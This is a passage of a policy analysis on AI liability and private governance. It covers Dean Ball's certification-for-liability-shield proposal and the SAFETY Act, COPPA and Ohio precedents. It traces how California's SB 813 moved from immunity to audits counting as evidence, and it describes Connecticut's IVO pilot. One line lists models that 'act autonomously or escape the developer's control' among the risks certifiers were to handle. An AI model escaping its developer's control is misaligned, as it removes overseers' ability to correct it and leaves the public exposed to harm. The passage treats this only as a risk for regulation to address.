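Ramakrishnan would keep tort law as a backstop even after governments introduce substantial regulation, because regulators may lack competence or come to serve the industry. He calls it "indefensible" to say that developers should have no liability for misuse they foreseeably enabled, a view he attributes to some people in the industry. He doesn't mention Ball's plan, which protects only certified developers and preserves liability for gross negligence.

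Ball's best reply is that certification would require more care than negligence law does, and would require it before anyone was hurt. This is a good answer if the certifiers are competent, but if they aren't, victims lose both proper testing and the right to sue for ordinary carelessness. Fewer lawsuits would also mean less evidence about whether certification works. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI, for example, have alleged that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Claims like that could help a commission notice that a certifier had missed something.

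Ramakrishnan and Ball both want independent supervision of developers. Ramakrishnan quotes a paper they wrote together in July 2025, in which they describe reducing uncertainty about the risks of frontier AI as perhaps the main task of regulation. They disagree mainly about what to do with lawsuits once independent supervision exists.

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the policy writer Leicht supports private governance in general but doubts that Ball's version would work when the stakes are highest. A developer that believes it is about to release a world-changing model may not care about lawsuits. It could refuse certification, or leave the scheme, just when outside scrutiny mattered most. Governments would therefore need their own ability to examine dangerous models, which would duplicate much of the private bodies' work. Leicht fears that politicians would let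 that ability decay once private bodies handled more routine problems.

Ball could reply that his plan doesn't stop governments from testing models themselves. His paper lists giving models to the government for national security testing among the practices a good system should encourage. But a developer that no longer wants protection from lawsuits can leave the voluntary scheme, so a legislature concerned about such a developer would also need a compulsory rule for the most dangerous models.

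Leicht also worries about secrecy. A government that considers advanced AI strategically important might exempt favoured developers from private certification, arguing that private bodies can't protect sensitive information. Certification would then burden other developers but not the most important ones. He would prefer the government to make certifiers meet strict security standards, but these would be expensive and would limit competition among certifiers. This problem looks manageable, since governments already clear private defence contractors to handle secrets, and a handful of developers wouldn't provide enough business for many certifiers anyway.

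He also points out that the plan depends on lawsuits remaining a serious threat. If reforms made tort law cheaper and more predictable, the shield would be worth less and fewer developers would join. Supporters of the plan would have a reason to resist reform, and developers of the next new technology would face the same bad system without a shield. But tort law also covers doctors, drivers and manufacturers, who will press for reform whatever happens in AI.

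Leicht's related point about choice is harder to answer. Ball wants certification to compete with existing law, so that developers can show which they prefer. But if lawsuits are as dangerous as Ball believes, developers will accept almost any certifier to escape them. Their joining would be very weak evidence that certification is any good. Only competition between certifiers would keep the price down, and it might do so by lowering standards.

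### Softer versions of the shield

Ball suggests an optional damage ceiling, above which developers could have either a rebuttable presumption or no protection. Courts usually determine the amount of damage during a lawsuit, so someone would have to estimate it beforehand. Ball would have the statute name a neutral party to do this.

Ball doubts that liability for the largest disasters would accomplish much. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, he argued that companies tend to ignore risks big enough to destroy them, because the outcome would be hopeless whatever they did. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets loses everything whether it causes $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage. He adds that negligence law still gives the developer some reason to be careful, because it won't have to pay if a jury finds that it was careful.

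A ceiling would therefore have most effect on harms that exceed it but that the developer could still afford to pay for. For a developer worth $5 billion, a $500 million ceiling would mainly affect harms between those two figures. Lowering the ceiling to $50 million would widen that range, but it would also expose the developer to more ordinary lawsuits and so give it less reason to join.

Ball also suggests making a developer retroactively liable for harm egregious enough to make it lose its certificate. This would prevent a developer from keeping its protection for the harm that showed it didn't deserve any. But developers would value the protection less because it would be less reliable.

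Some of Ball's readers preferred insurance to protection from lawsuits. Ball replied that insurers don't want to cover frontier AI because nobody can model the risks, although he expects some system of prices to emerge once there is enough data. One reader objected that certifiers couldn't model the risks either. That is a serious problem if a certificate is supposed to show that a model is safe. A certifier could more honestly confirm that a developer has taken the known precautions, but this would be weak grounds for removing liability for dangers that nobody yet knows about.

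### Ball's later positions

Later in 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed a federal statute that left out the exchange. The draft describes the tort tradition as "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to governing AI. Courts would consider how a developer had distributed its model and who had controlled the system that caused the harm, but the draft creates no new defence, so the pensioner's claim would go ahead much as it does now.

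The draft relies on disclosure instead. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research and development over three years would have to publish their safety policies, including when and how they use independent verifiers. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this requirement. For three years, states could not impose new obligations on how developers build and release models in the areas of algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health.

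The praise for tort law is hard to reconcile with the April paper, which found it ill-suited to governing frontier development. But the two plans could coexist. The draft would probably have allowed states to adopt a voluntary certification scheme, since such a scheme imposes no obligations, and the draft mentions verification organisations "recognized by State or Federal law".

Ball still seems to support private governance. In July 2026 Weil named him among its leading advocates and reported that he compares it to bank supervision. The comparison fits the plan's regular audits and its focus on whole companies, but not its voluntary membership, because a bank can't opt out of supervision and keep taking deposits.

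## Liability protection for approved products in other fields

American law already gives some companies legal protection in return for accepting outside standards, as Ball proposes for AI developers. The main example is a federal law on anti-terrorism products. Similar arrangements cover websites for children and companies that store personal data.

### How the SAFETY Act limits lawsuits

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, companies that sold security equipment feared that victims of the next attack would sue them for failing to stop it. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which appears in the United States Code (2023) as *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies*. The act lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism products and services, and limits the claims their sellers can face after an attack.

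The lower level of approval is called designation. The seller has to carry as much liability insurance as the Department of Homeland Security requires, and that amount caps its total liability for claims arising from an attack. Victims can't win punitive damages, and the court reduces their awards by any compensation they receive from other sources. Under the department's regulation, which FindLaw's *Litigation management* reproduces, victims can sue only the seller, not the stadium or office building owner who bought the product. The department also gives designations to promising products that are still being tested.

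The higher level is certification. The department reviews the design and decides whether the product will work and is "safe for use as intended". If the department certifies the product, a court presumes that the seller has the government contractor defence, which judges developed to protect companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. The Act extends this defence to products that the seller designed itself and sold to private customers.

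Suppose a company sells a stadium a faulty scanner, an attacker carries a bomb past it, and the explosion causes $300 million in damage. The department has required the company to carry $10 million of insurance.

| Status of the scanner | What the victims can recover from the seller |
|---|---|
| Not approved | Up to $300 million, plus any punitive damages, if they win their case and the seller can pay |
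| Designated | At most $10 million between them, or about 3 cents for each dollar of loss |
| Certified | Nothing, unless the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in its application |

Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that is much stronger than the presumption of reasonable care Ball accepts as a fallback. Even proof that the company was grossly negligent in building the scanner wouldn't overcome it. The White House budget office, in *Detailed Information on the Science and Technology* (2008), describes the result as "total liability immunity".

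The insurance rule would work badly for frontier AI. The department can't require a seller to buy more insurance than is reasonably available on the world market at a cost that wouldn't unreasonably distort the product's price. The cap on liability therefore reflects what insurers will sell, however much damage an attack might do. Insurers are reluctant to cover frontier models, so this rule would set the lowest caps for the models that people understand least.

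### Who checks the products, and who applied

The government pays for the reviews. According to the budget office, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, conducts at least three technical evaluations and two economic reviews of each product, and officials and lawyers then examine the application. The process is supposed to take 120 days. In 2007, it cost an average of about $29,500 per application. Sellers neither choose nor pay the reviewers, so they can't look for a lenient one. This avoids the main conflict of interest in paid inspection. But the reviewers rely on safety analyses that the seller provides.

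Few companies obtained approval at first. Lipowicz (2007), in *Safety Act awards continue, although slower*, reported three approvals in 2004, 46 in 2005 and 84 in 2006. The legal protection did not change over this period, so better administration probably explains much of the increase. Some early applications had waited more than a year. The Department of Homeland Security (2006) concluded that it needed to change its rules and procedures further to achieve what Congress had intended, and began offering consultations before companies applied. Between 2006 and 2007, the average processing time fell from 163 days to 113, while applications rose from 104 to 170. A legislature could likewise offer AI developers generous liability protection and still attract few applicants if certification were slow.

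The programme eventually became popular. HSToday reported that the department had passed 1,000 approvals after 15 years. HigherGov's *S&T - Safety Act Management System*, an undated listing of the programme's software, gives a total of 1,150. The 2025 approvals in the Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* include the security programmes of One World Trade Center and the Philadelphia Eagles' football stadium. Most of the recent approvals last about five years.

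It is much less clear whether the programme has made anyone safer. The Act directs the department to consider whether a product would probably stay off the market without protection, but the Eagles' stadium would surely have had guards and cameras anyway. Its owners may have improved their security to win approval, or they may have received legal protection for existing measures.

The budget office rated the programme "Effective" in 2008. Its measures were the numbers of applications, awards and outreach events, along with processing time and cost. It also planned to count how many sellers renewed their approvals, which would show that they valued the protection. None of these measures shows whether approved scanners catch more weapons than unapproved ones. Attacks are too rare to reveal a difference, but the department could send testers with fake weapons through both kinds of scanner and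 compare the results.

### The Las Vegas shooting

In October 2017 a gunman in a room at the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired on a music festival below, killing dozens of people. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival ground. In July 2018 it sued victims who had sued the company or threatened to, more than 800 of them in California and more than 200 in Nevada, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018). MGM asked federal judges to declare that it owed the victims nothing, and sought no money from them (Fortune, 2018).

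MGM based its argument on the designation and certification held by Contemporary Services Corporation, which provided security at the festival. The Nevada Independent reported that MGM claimed to share this protection as a "downstream user" of the company's services. The regulation partly supports this argument, because it allows claims over the failure of an approved service only against the seller. But a claim that hotel staff failed to notice the gunman's weapons has little to do with the contractor's work guarding the festival. In the ABA Journal article *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting victims*, Washington lawyer Brian Finch said MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle". Finch called the case the first test of the Act in 15 years.

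MGM also lacked a determination by the Secretary of Homeland Security that the shooting was an act of terrorism, which the Act requires before it protects sellers. The FBI hadn't called the shooting terrorism either, because the gunman had no clear motive. The Act defines terrorism as an unlawful act that causes harm and uses a weapon or other method intended to cause mass destruction, injury or loss. The shooting seems to fit this definition, which doesn't mention motive. In its complaint, MGM argued that the Act covered "mass violence", a term that the Act doesn't use.

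In 2019 MGM agreed to settle with the victims for up to $800 million, so the courts never finally resolved either question. An AI statute could produce the same disputes. Many companies build products on models they buy from a developer, and a hospital that used a certified model carelessly might claim the developer's protection as a downstream user. The statute would have to specify whether it covers such customers. If it treated misuse and malfunction differently, as Ball's shield does, it would also have to specify who decides which caused a harm.

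### Approved programmes for children's privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 restricts how websites and apps collect information from children under 13. Companies can choose to join a programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the law treats those that follow the programme's rules as compliant. kidSAFE's *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor* advertises this status to customers as "deemed compliance". COPPA doesn't let parents sue, so the programmes mainly protect companies from government enforcement.

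This scheme resembles a licensing authority with competing IVOs more than any other existing scheme does. The FTC takes public comments on each proposed programme and decides within 180 days. Each programme must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule. According to the National Law Review, each programme must also review every member's practices each year and discipline those that break the rules. Members pay for this supervision. In 2017, the law firm King & Spalding noted that TRUSTe, one of the seven programmes approved at the time, was a for-profit company that charged a yearly fee.

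A recurring concern is whether the programmes supervise their members properly. According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014), some commenters on kidSAFE's application doubted that it could make its members comply, and kidSAFE revised its plan before the FTC approved it. Later in 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews across its privacy certifications. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and kept its COPPA approval.

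In 2021 the FTC went further and removed another programme, run by Aristotle International, from its list of seven approved programmes. FTC staff had earlier warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough, the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported. The removal is modest evidence for Hadfield's claim that governments can realistically remove a private regulator when its customers can switch to another. Aristotle's members had six other programmes to choose from, but a certifier of frontier models might have only one or two competitors, and those might have no staff to spare for new clients.

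The programmes have attracted members, but the number of members is weak evidence of the reward's value without knowing how many companies could have joined. It is also hard to tell whether children's privacy improved. A simple comparison of members with other companies could mislead in either direction, because careful companies may be more likely to join, but so may companies that expect trouble with the FTC. Amendments that the FTC completed in 2025 require programmes to give the commission more information about their work and to publish lists of their members, so researchers can now at least identify which companies to compare.

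### Ohio's defence for companies that suffer data breaches

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies legal protection without involving a certifier. A company with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework has an affirmative defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) lists the recognised frameworks, which include standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, for companies already subject to them, federal rules on health and financial data. Burgess notes in *Ohio's Data Protection Act* (2018) that the law relies on this incentive instead of penalties.

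No official examines the company's security beforehand, so after a breach the company has to convince a court that its programme was good enough. The law firm ZwillGen expected this to be difficult, because some of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard process for certifying that a company follows them. The federal rule on health data also leaves companies some choice over which measures to adopt. A company can therefore spend heavily on security and still not know whether it has the defence, which makes the defence less of an incentive. A certificate from an IVO could give a developer more certainty, but the developer would have to pay for it.

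Companies don't register to use the Ohio defence, so there is no list from which to count them. A count would also exaggerate the law's influence, because hospitals and banks had to follow the federal rules anyway. Most writing on the law is legal commentary, and the law's effect on security remains unclear. A researcher could compare breaches in Ohio with those in similar states before and after 2018, but companies with better security may also detect and report more of their breaches.

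### Why AI models are harder to approve

A five-year approval makes some sense for a scanner, which does much the same job for all five years. AI models change almost weekly, so an approval that long could cover more than 200 versions. Training meant to make a model better at programming might also make it better at breaking into computers, and the developer might not notice until somebody tested for it.

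COPPA programmes and the Ohio law avoid part of this problem because they judge how a company handles data, and a company can keep handling data properly as its products change. Ball's certificate for the whole developer is similar. But a developer could follow every required step and still release a model that can help with biological weapons, because the required tests missed that ability.

The department's standard that a product be "safe for use as intended" is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. A scanner has one intended use, while people use the same chatbot to write letters, check contracts and ask about their medicines. A reviewer can't test every use, and many harmful requests look like ordinary ones. For example, a request to draft a message from a bank might come from the bank's staff or from someone trying to swindle a pensioner.

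The existing laws limit this difficulty by tying protection to a particular kind of claim. The seller of an approved scanner isn't protected if the scanner gives a guard an electric shock on an ordinary day, and the Ohio defence doesn't help a company whose delivery van hits someone. An AI statute could similarly protect a developer only against claims for harms its certifier had tested for. If the certifier had tested the chatbot for fraud but not its effect on suicidal users, the developer would have a defence against the pensioner but not against the family of a user who died. Developers would find this less attractive than a general shield, but they could get more protection by paying for more tests.

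## California's SB 813: from immunity to evidence in court

SB 813 first offered certified AI developers almost complete protection from injury lawsuits, much as Ball's plan did, but the version that became law offers them none. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. A month later its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for MROs, which Fathom sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version on 9 September 2026.

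One injury claim shows how much changed. Suppose a man asks a certified chatbot whether he can take two medicines together. It wrongly tells him that he can, he suffers permanent kidney damage, and he sues the developer for $400,000. The developer's testers had reported this kind of error two months earlier, and the company released the model anyway. That looks careless, but nobody at the company meant to hurt him. (A fraud victim would be a worse test, because the 2025 versions covered only personal injury and property damage, and a court might not count money lost to a swindler as either.)

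### The 2025 bill

Under the March 2025 text, certification at the time of the injury was "an affirmative defense to liability", except against claims of "intentional misconduct". The patient would therefore lose even if the testers' report proved negligence or recklessness. Ball's shield would at least have let him argue that the developer was grossly negligent.

The defence also protected companies that used a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The committee feared that companies would avoid examining certified products, because knowing about a danger might later help to prove intent.

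The state attorney general had to designate at least one MRO, for a renewable term of three years. Each applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would:

- audit models, before and after release, to verify that developers had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices
- deal with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape the developer's control
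- make developers disclose the risks they found, their incidents and their attempts to reduce risk
- decide what a certificate covered, how long it lasted and which changes to a model required a new one
- collect data for public reports without exposing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law
- train and certify any outside testing firms it used
- protect whistleblowers at certified developers
- respond when a developer stopped complying after certification
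- report on wider risks and benefits to society
- work with federal authorities and other states.

The bill left the pass marks to the MROs. An MRO would decide how often a chatbot could give dangerous medical advice and still be certified, and how much a developer could change the chatbot before it needed a new certificate. The attorney general could accept or reject an MRO's plan but not modify it. MROs would also audit their own independence each year and report the results.

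The attorney general could revoke an MRO's designation if its plan was materially misleading, if it systematically ignored the plan or lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused "significant harm". The patient's injury would probably meet that last condition only if it was part of a wider pattern.

### The case against immunity

If the patient's suit were dismissed, he would have to bear his costs himself or pass them to his health insurer or a public programme. The bill had no compensation fund, and the only penalty for a bad MRO was losing its designation, which would not compensate him. In the pedestrian example, the Judiciary Committee thought the only party the family might still pursue was the attorney general, for designating the MRO.

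The committee contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill, vetoed by Newsom, that would have set a minimum level of safety for powerful models. It thought SB 813 would in effect set a maximum, because a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than its MRO required. It also expected MROs to lower their standards to attract clients, and doubted that the attorney general could monitor them.

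Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, imagined an armed AI drone accidentally shooting down a passenger plane. The developer would be immune if it held a certificate at that moment, even if the MRO had begun to withdraw it and the attorney general had begun to remove the MRO. The groups also objected that the attorney general would have to designate someone even if no applicant was good enough. They preferred that the legislature require developers to submit to regulation, as it does for other dangerous products.

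The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people and so have a financial interest in lawsuits, made probably the best argument against the shield. They argued that a developer that follows good MRO standards can already tell a court so, and that one that follows bad standards doesn't deserve protection for it. This doesn't explain why a developer would pay for certification, but it is a strong answer to the claim that careful developers need immunity.

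McNerney replied that independent experts could write strong standards and keep them up to date without burdening developers with "endless red tape". According to the bill's findings, reducing the risk of lawsuits would encourage both investment and greater care, but neither the findings nor McNerney's reply covered who should pay the patient.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom's later defence of the bill, which compared the private bodies to the board that writes American accounting standards and to LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. The bill no longer offered immunity by then, and these comparisons wouldn't have supported immunity either, because a builder with a LEED rating still has to pay if a careless design injures someone.

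### How the shield disappeared

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 10 votes to none in April 2025, after McNerney agreed to weaken its liability protection. In the new version, as the Senate Appropriations Committee described it in May, certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and companies that only used a certified model lost their protection. The amendments also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for MROs, including a requirement to disclose their donors and income from certification.

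A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". That standard is easy to meet, and the testers' report would probably have met it, so the presumption would hardly have changed the patient's case. The legal reward had therefore lost most of its value within about five weeks of first appearing.

The Appropriations Committee then held the bill back on 23 May 2025, the last event recorded in Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025). California's legislative session lasts two years, so McNerney was able to revive the bill in January 2026.

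The January version replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and renamed the private bodies IVOs, which would still certify models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. The Senate's summary lists no effect on lawsuits, although the cost estimate in the same document still mentions the presumption, apparently because it repeats the 2025 estimate. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". That was fair, because a certificate would now help a developer only as far as it persuaded customers or, under ordinary law, a jury.

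By July, the bill called for the commission to publish two levels of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met the state's legal minimum, and IVOs would check whether it substantially exceeded it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee's amendments added the sentence on lawsuits that remains in the law.

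The Assembly's appropriations committee expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars. In late August, McNerney dropped the commission and the two levels of standards, and gave a smaller job to the Government Operations Agency, which already houses the state's technology department. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, and the Senate agreed 37 to 0.

| Version | Who designates the private bodies | Legal reward | The patient's suit |
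|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defence | He loses unless he proves intentional misconduct. |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The testers' report probably overcomes the presumption, and the case goes on. |
| January 2026 | State commission | None in the bill | The case goes on under ordinary negligence law. |
| July 2026 | State commission | An audit is relevant evidence | The jury weighs the audit against the testers' report. |
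| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence | The jury weighs the audit against the testers' report. |

### What the law requires

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for its "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". It doesn't mention certificates. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and each IVO agrees with its customer on what to examine and what counts as a good result.

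By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs, its application requirements and its procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. The law sets no date for the first designation, although a news report reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says the state must certify IVOs by the same deadline. The law takes effect in January 2027, so developers may have to wait a year or more after that before they can hire an IVO.

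Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The IVOs will therefore write the tests, and the agency will judge whether they are good enough. The agency must consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies, and align its own criteria with existing audit rules as far as practicable.

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, though the IVO will still want to be hired again next year. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is free of the company's control and has "no operational or management dependence" on it. A draft from earlier in August had ruled out financial dependence as well. Under the final wording, an IVO that earned most of its income from one developer wouldn't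 automatically be disqualified, but the agency would have to consider whether the money affected the IVO's judgment.

The same news report says that METR, an independent evaluator, used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models when it investigated OpenAI's part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The law's rule on fees doesn't mention such gifts, so the agency would have to deal with them under its general criteria for conflicts of interest.

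The agency must convene working groups to help it identify standards and write its criteria, and then report their findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill shut industry out of the MROs. The engineers will bring knowledge that the agency lacks, but they will also be advising on how the state should choose their employers' examiners. The law doesn't limit their share of the seats, though the agency makes the decisions.

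**Annual reports.** Starting a year after its designation, each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and gives any changes to its funding, governance or application. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if it describes what it removed and why. The 2025 bill would have required much more, including the combined results of certification, the remedies that MROs had prescribed and whether developers had carried them out. The final law doesn't require the report to mention even serious faults that the IVO finds in the models it examines.

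When deciding whether to suspend an IVO, the agency must consider failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. This list omits two grounds from 2025, obsolete methods and significant harm from a model that the body had approved. The agency could probably treat obsolete methods as incompetence, but harm is harder to fit under the listed grounds because even a competent IVO may miss something.

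The 2025 bill would have let the attorney general charge MROs for the cost of supervising them. The final version of SB 813 includes no such fee, so the agency will presumably need money from the state budget to check IVOs properly.

### What the jury hears

Under the law, an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of ..." in a suit over harm from an AI system. In the patient's case, the developer could tell the jury that an auditor had examined its safety procedures, and the patient could respond with the testers' report. If the jury believed that a careful company would have fixed the error, he could recover the full $400,000.

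This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do without any statute. It is also weaker than the legal effect of verification in Connecticut's pilot.

The clause refers to the fact that someone performed an audit, not to whether the developer passed it, so the patient could use the audit too. If the auditor had warned the developer about dangerous medical advice, the audit would be some of the patient's best evidence.

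It is less clear which audits count. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that the law doesn't define an "identified" standard. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, but the law doesn't specify whether considering a standard is enough to give it weight in court. The clause also doesn't require an IVO to perform the audit.

Another difficulty is that the law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. In its letter of support, Anthropic distinguished these audits from the tests it expects IVOs to run on the models themselves. If a court read "audit" in the lawsuit clause as meaning only a covered audit, the clause might not apply to an IVO's test of the chatbot's medical advice. The developer could still offer the test as ordinary evidence,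 so the loss would be small, but the law would then support audits of internal controls more clearly than model tests, which are more informative.

The law also says that failing to comply with a standard doesn't "solely" create liability, so the patient can still cite the failure alongside other evidence. The Business Software Alliance feared that voluntary audits would become expected in practice. If most large developers hired auditors, a jury might well ask why one hadn't.

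### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* that they would amend their bills so that the two worked together. SB 813 creates a voluntary distinction for expert evaluators, while AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for anyone who sells covered AI audits.

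CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors will pay an annual fee that can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. They must publish a description of their procedures and state the basis for any accuracy claims. An IVO that conducts covered audits must also register.

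AB 1405's independence rules are more specific than SB 813's. An auditor can't examine a system that it helped to design or operate, or take on an audit where another interest would impair its objectivity. Individuals can't seek work with a company while auditing it, or take part in the audit if they held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law doesn't, so an auditor could accept a job offer the day after finishing, as long as negotiations hadn't started during the audit, which would be difficult to check.

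After each audit, the company receives a signed report on what the auditor examined, what it found, what it could not assess and how the company could fix each deficiency. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for ten years. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. Members of the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, and it can remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Auditors can't punish employees who report violations.

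The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its requirements on independence and the contents of reports. The agency refers suspected violations by accountants to the California Board of Accountancy. This arrangement avoids duplication, and accountants know a lot about independence and record-keeping. But a firm with excellent accounting controls may still know very little about how language models fail.

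AB 1405 doesn't require any company to have an audit. Legislative staff wrote in August 2026 that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, despite several attempts. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 in a letter that called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The two laws partly address that complaint by creating a supply of accountable auditors, although the state has not yet created much demand for them.

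### Who supported the final version

Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 813 after the bill lost its liability shield. Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators could "check the homework" of developers, and called for more work to make such evaluation compulsory. This went further than its position in 2024, when it expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted to experiment first. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and said the government should be able to block the release of unsafe ones.

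OpenAI backed both laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The *Washington Examiner* reported that OpenAI endorsed these and two other California AI bills, which dealt with children's use of companion chatbots and with biological threats.

This support shows that the two companies could accept a framework without immunity. It is weaker evidence that they will use the framework, because endorsing a voluntary law doesn't commit them to anything. They may also hope that a working system in California will influence whatever Congress makes compulsory.

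Business groups opposed the bill both with and without the liability shield. In 2025 TechNet wanted California to rely on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and the Chamber of Commerce complained about vague terms such as "heightened care". In 2026 both warned that separate state rules would conflict. The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent listed in the final Senate analysis, added that the bill didn't do enough to ensure IVOs were competent. These groups represent many companies that use AI as well as some that build it, so their early opposition doesn't show that frontier developers placed little value on immunity.

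### Why a developer might still join

The value of an audit at trial is probably too small to persuade many developers. For example, a developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in liability, a tenth of it under California law, would save $200,000 a year if audits impressed juries enough to reduce the California share by 10%. That is half the value of the computing that METR used in a single investigation, and the developer could get some of the saving without SB 813.

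An audit can also increase liability. It may produce a dated list of faults, which the patient's lawyers could ask for, and neither law makes such reports confidential in court. A developer that fixes the faults can show the jury that it acted responsibly, but if it ignores them, the list helps the patient prove his case. This gives audited companies a good reason to fix faults, but it also brings back the old problem that a company may prefer not to look for them.

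Customers give AI companies a better reason to seek verification. A hospital choosing between two medical chatbots might insist on a report from an IVO, much as businesses ask software suppliers for outside security audits. Fathom relied on this argument in 2026, predicting that verified companies would gain an advantage over competitors and that other states would come to accept California's IVOs. The final law makes that advantage harder to gain. It sets no common pass mark, so two IVOs could test different things and the hospital would have to compare their methods itself. The two-level standards in the July version would have given customers something simpler to look for. The agency must also state that publishing its criteria doesn't mean it endorses any AI system.

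Insurers are reluctant to cover frontier AI, but they could offer lower premiums to developers that hire IVOs. The IVOs' annual reports needn't include results, so insurers would have to get the data from developers.

Reputation may matter more for the largest companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly supported independent evaluation, so they would find it awkward to refuse to hire an IVO once California had designated some.

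The strongest reason may be that audits will become compulsory elsewhere. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The Illinois legislature had already passed a bill requiring large frontier developers to have yearly audits. A developer that must pay for an audit in one state could reuse much of the work in California at little extra cost, and SB 813 requires the agency to accept equivalent reports where practicable.

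These reasons matter little to the company that ignored its testers' warning about the two medicines, and SB 813 does not require it to take part.

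## Connecticut's pilot and the bills in Virginia and Ohio

Connecticut authorised IVOs a few months before California did, but only as a pilot with at most five. Legislators first put the pilot in SB 5, a broad AI law enacted on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. They then replaced its text with a very similar version in section 47 of HB 5222. The final version, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection, which will run the pilot, therefore has no applicants yet.

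An earlier draft of SB 5 included a safe harbour under the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws for AI users that followed an approved programme, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). It would also have given them a chance to correct violations. The enacted pilot gives companies no protection from state enforcement.

### What an IVO must show

An applicant has to name the harms it wants to prevent. For each risk it must propose:

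- a definition of the acceptable level of risk
- measurable metrics, with target levels and the data behind them
- a method for checking that verified models keep meeting the targets.

For example, an IVO that wanted to verify medical chatbots might propose a limit of one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions about combining medicines. It would also have to describe its audit methods, staff qualifications, conflict-of-interest policies and, where appropriate, how its work fits with guidance from bodies such as NIST.

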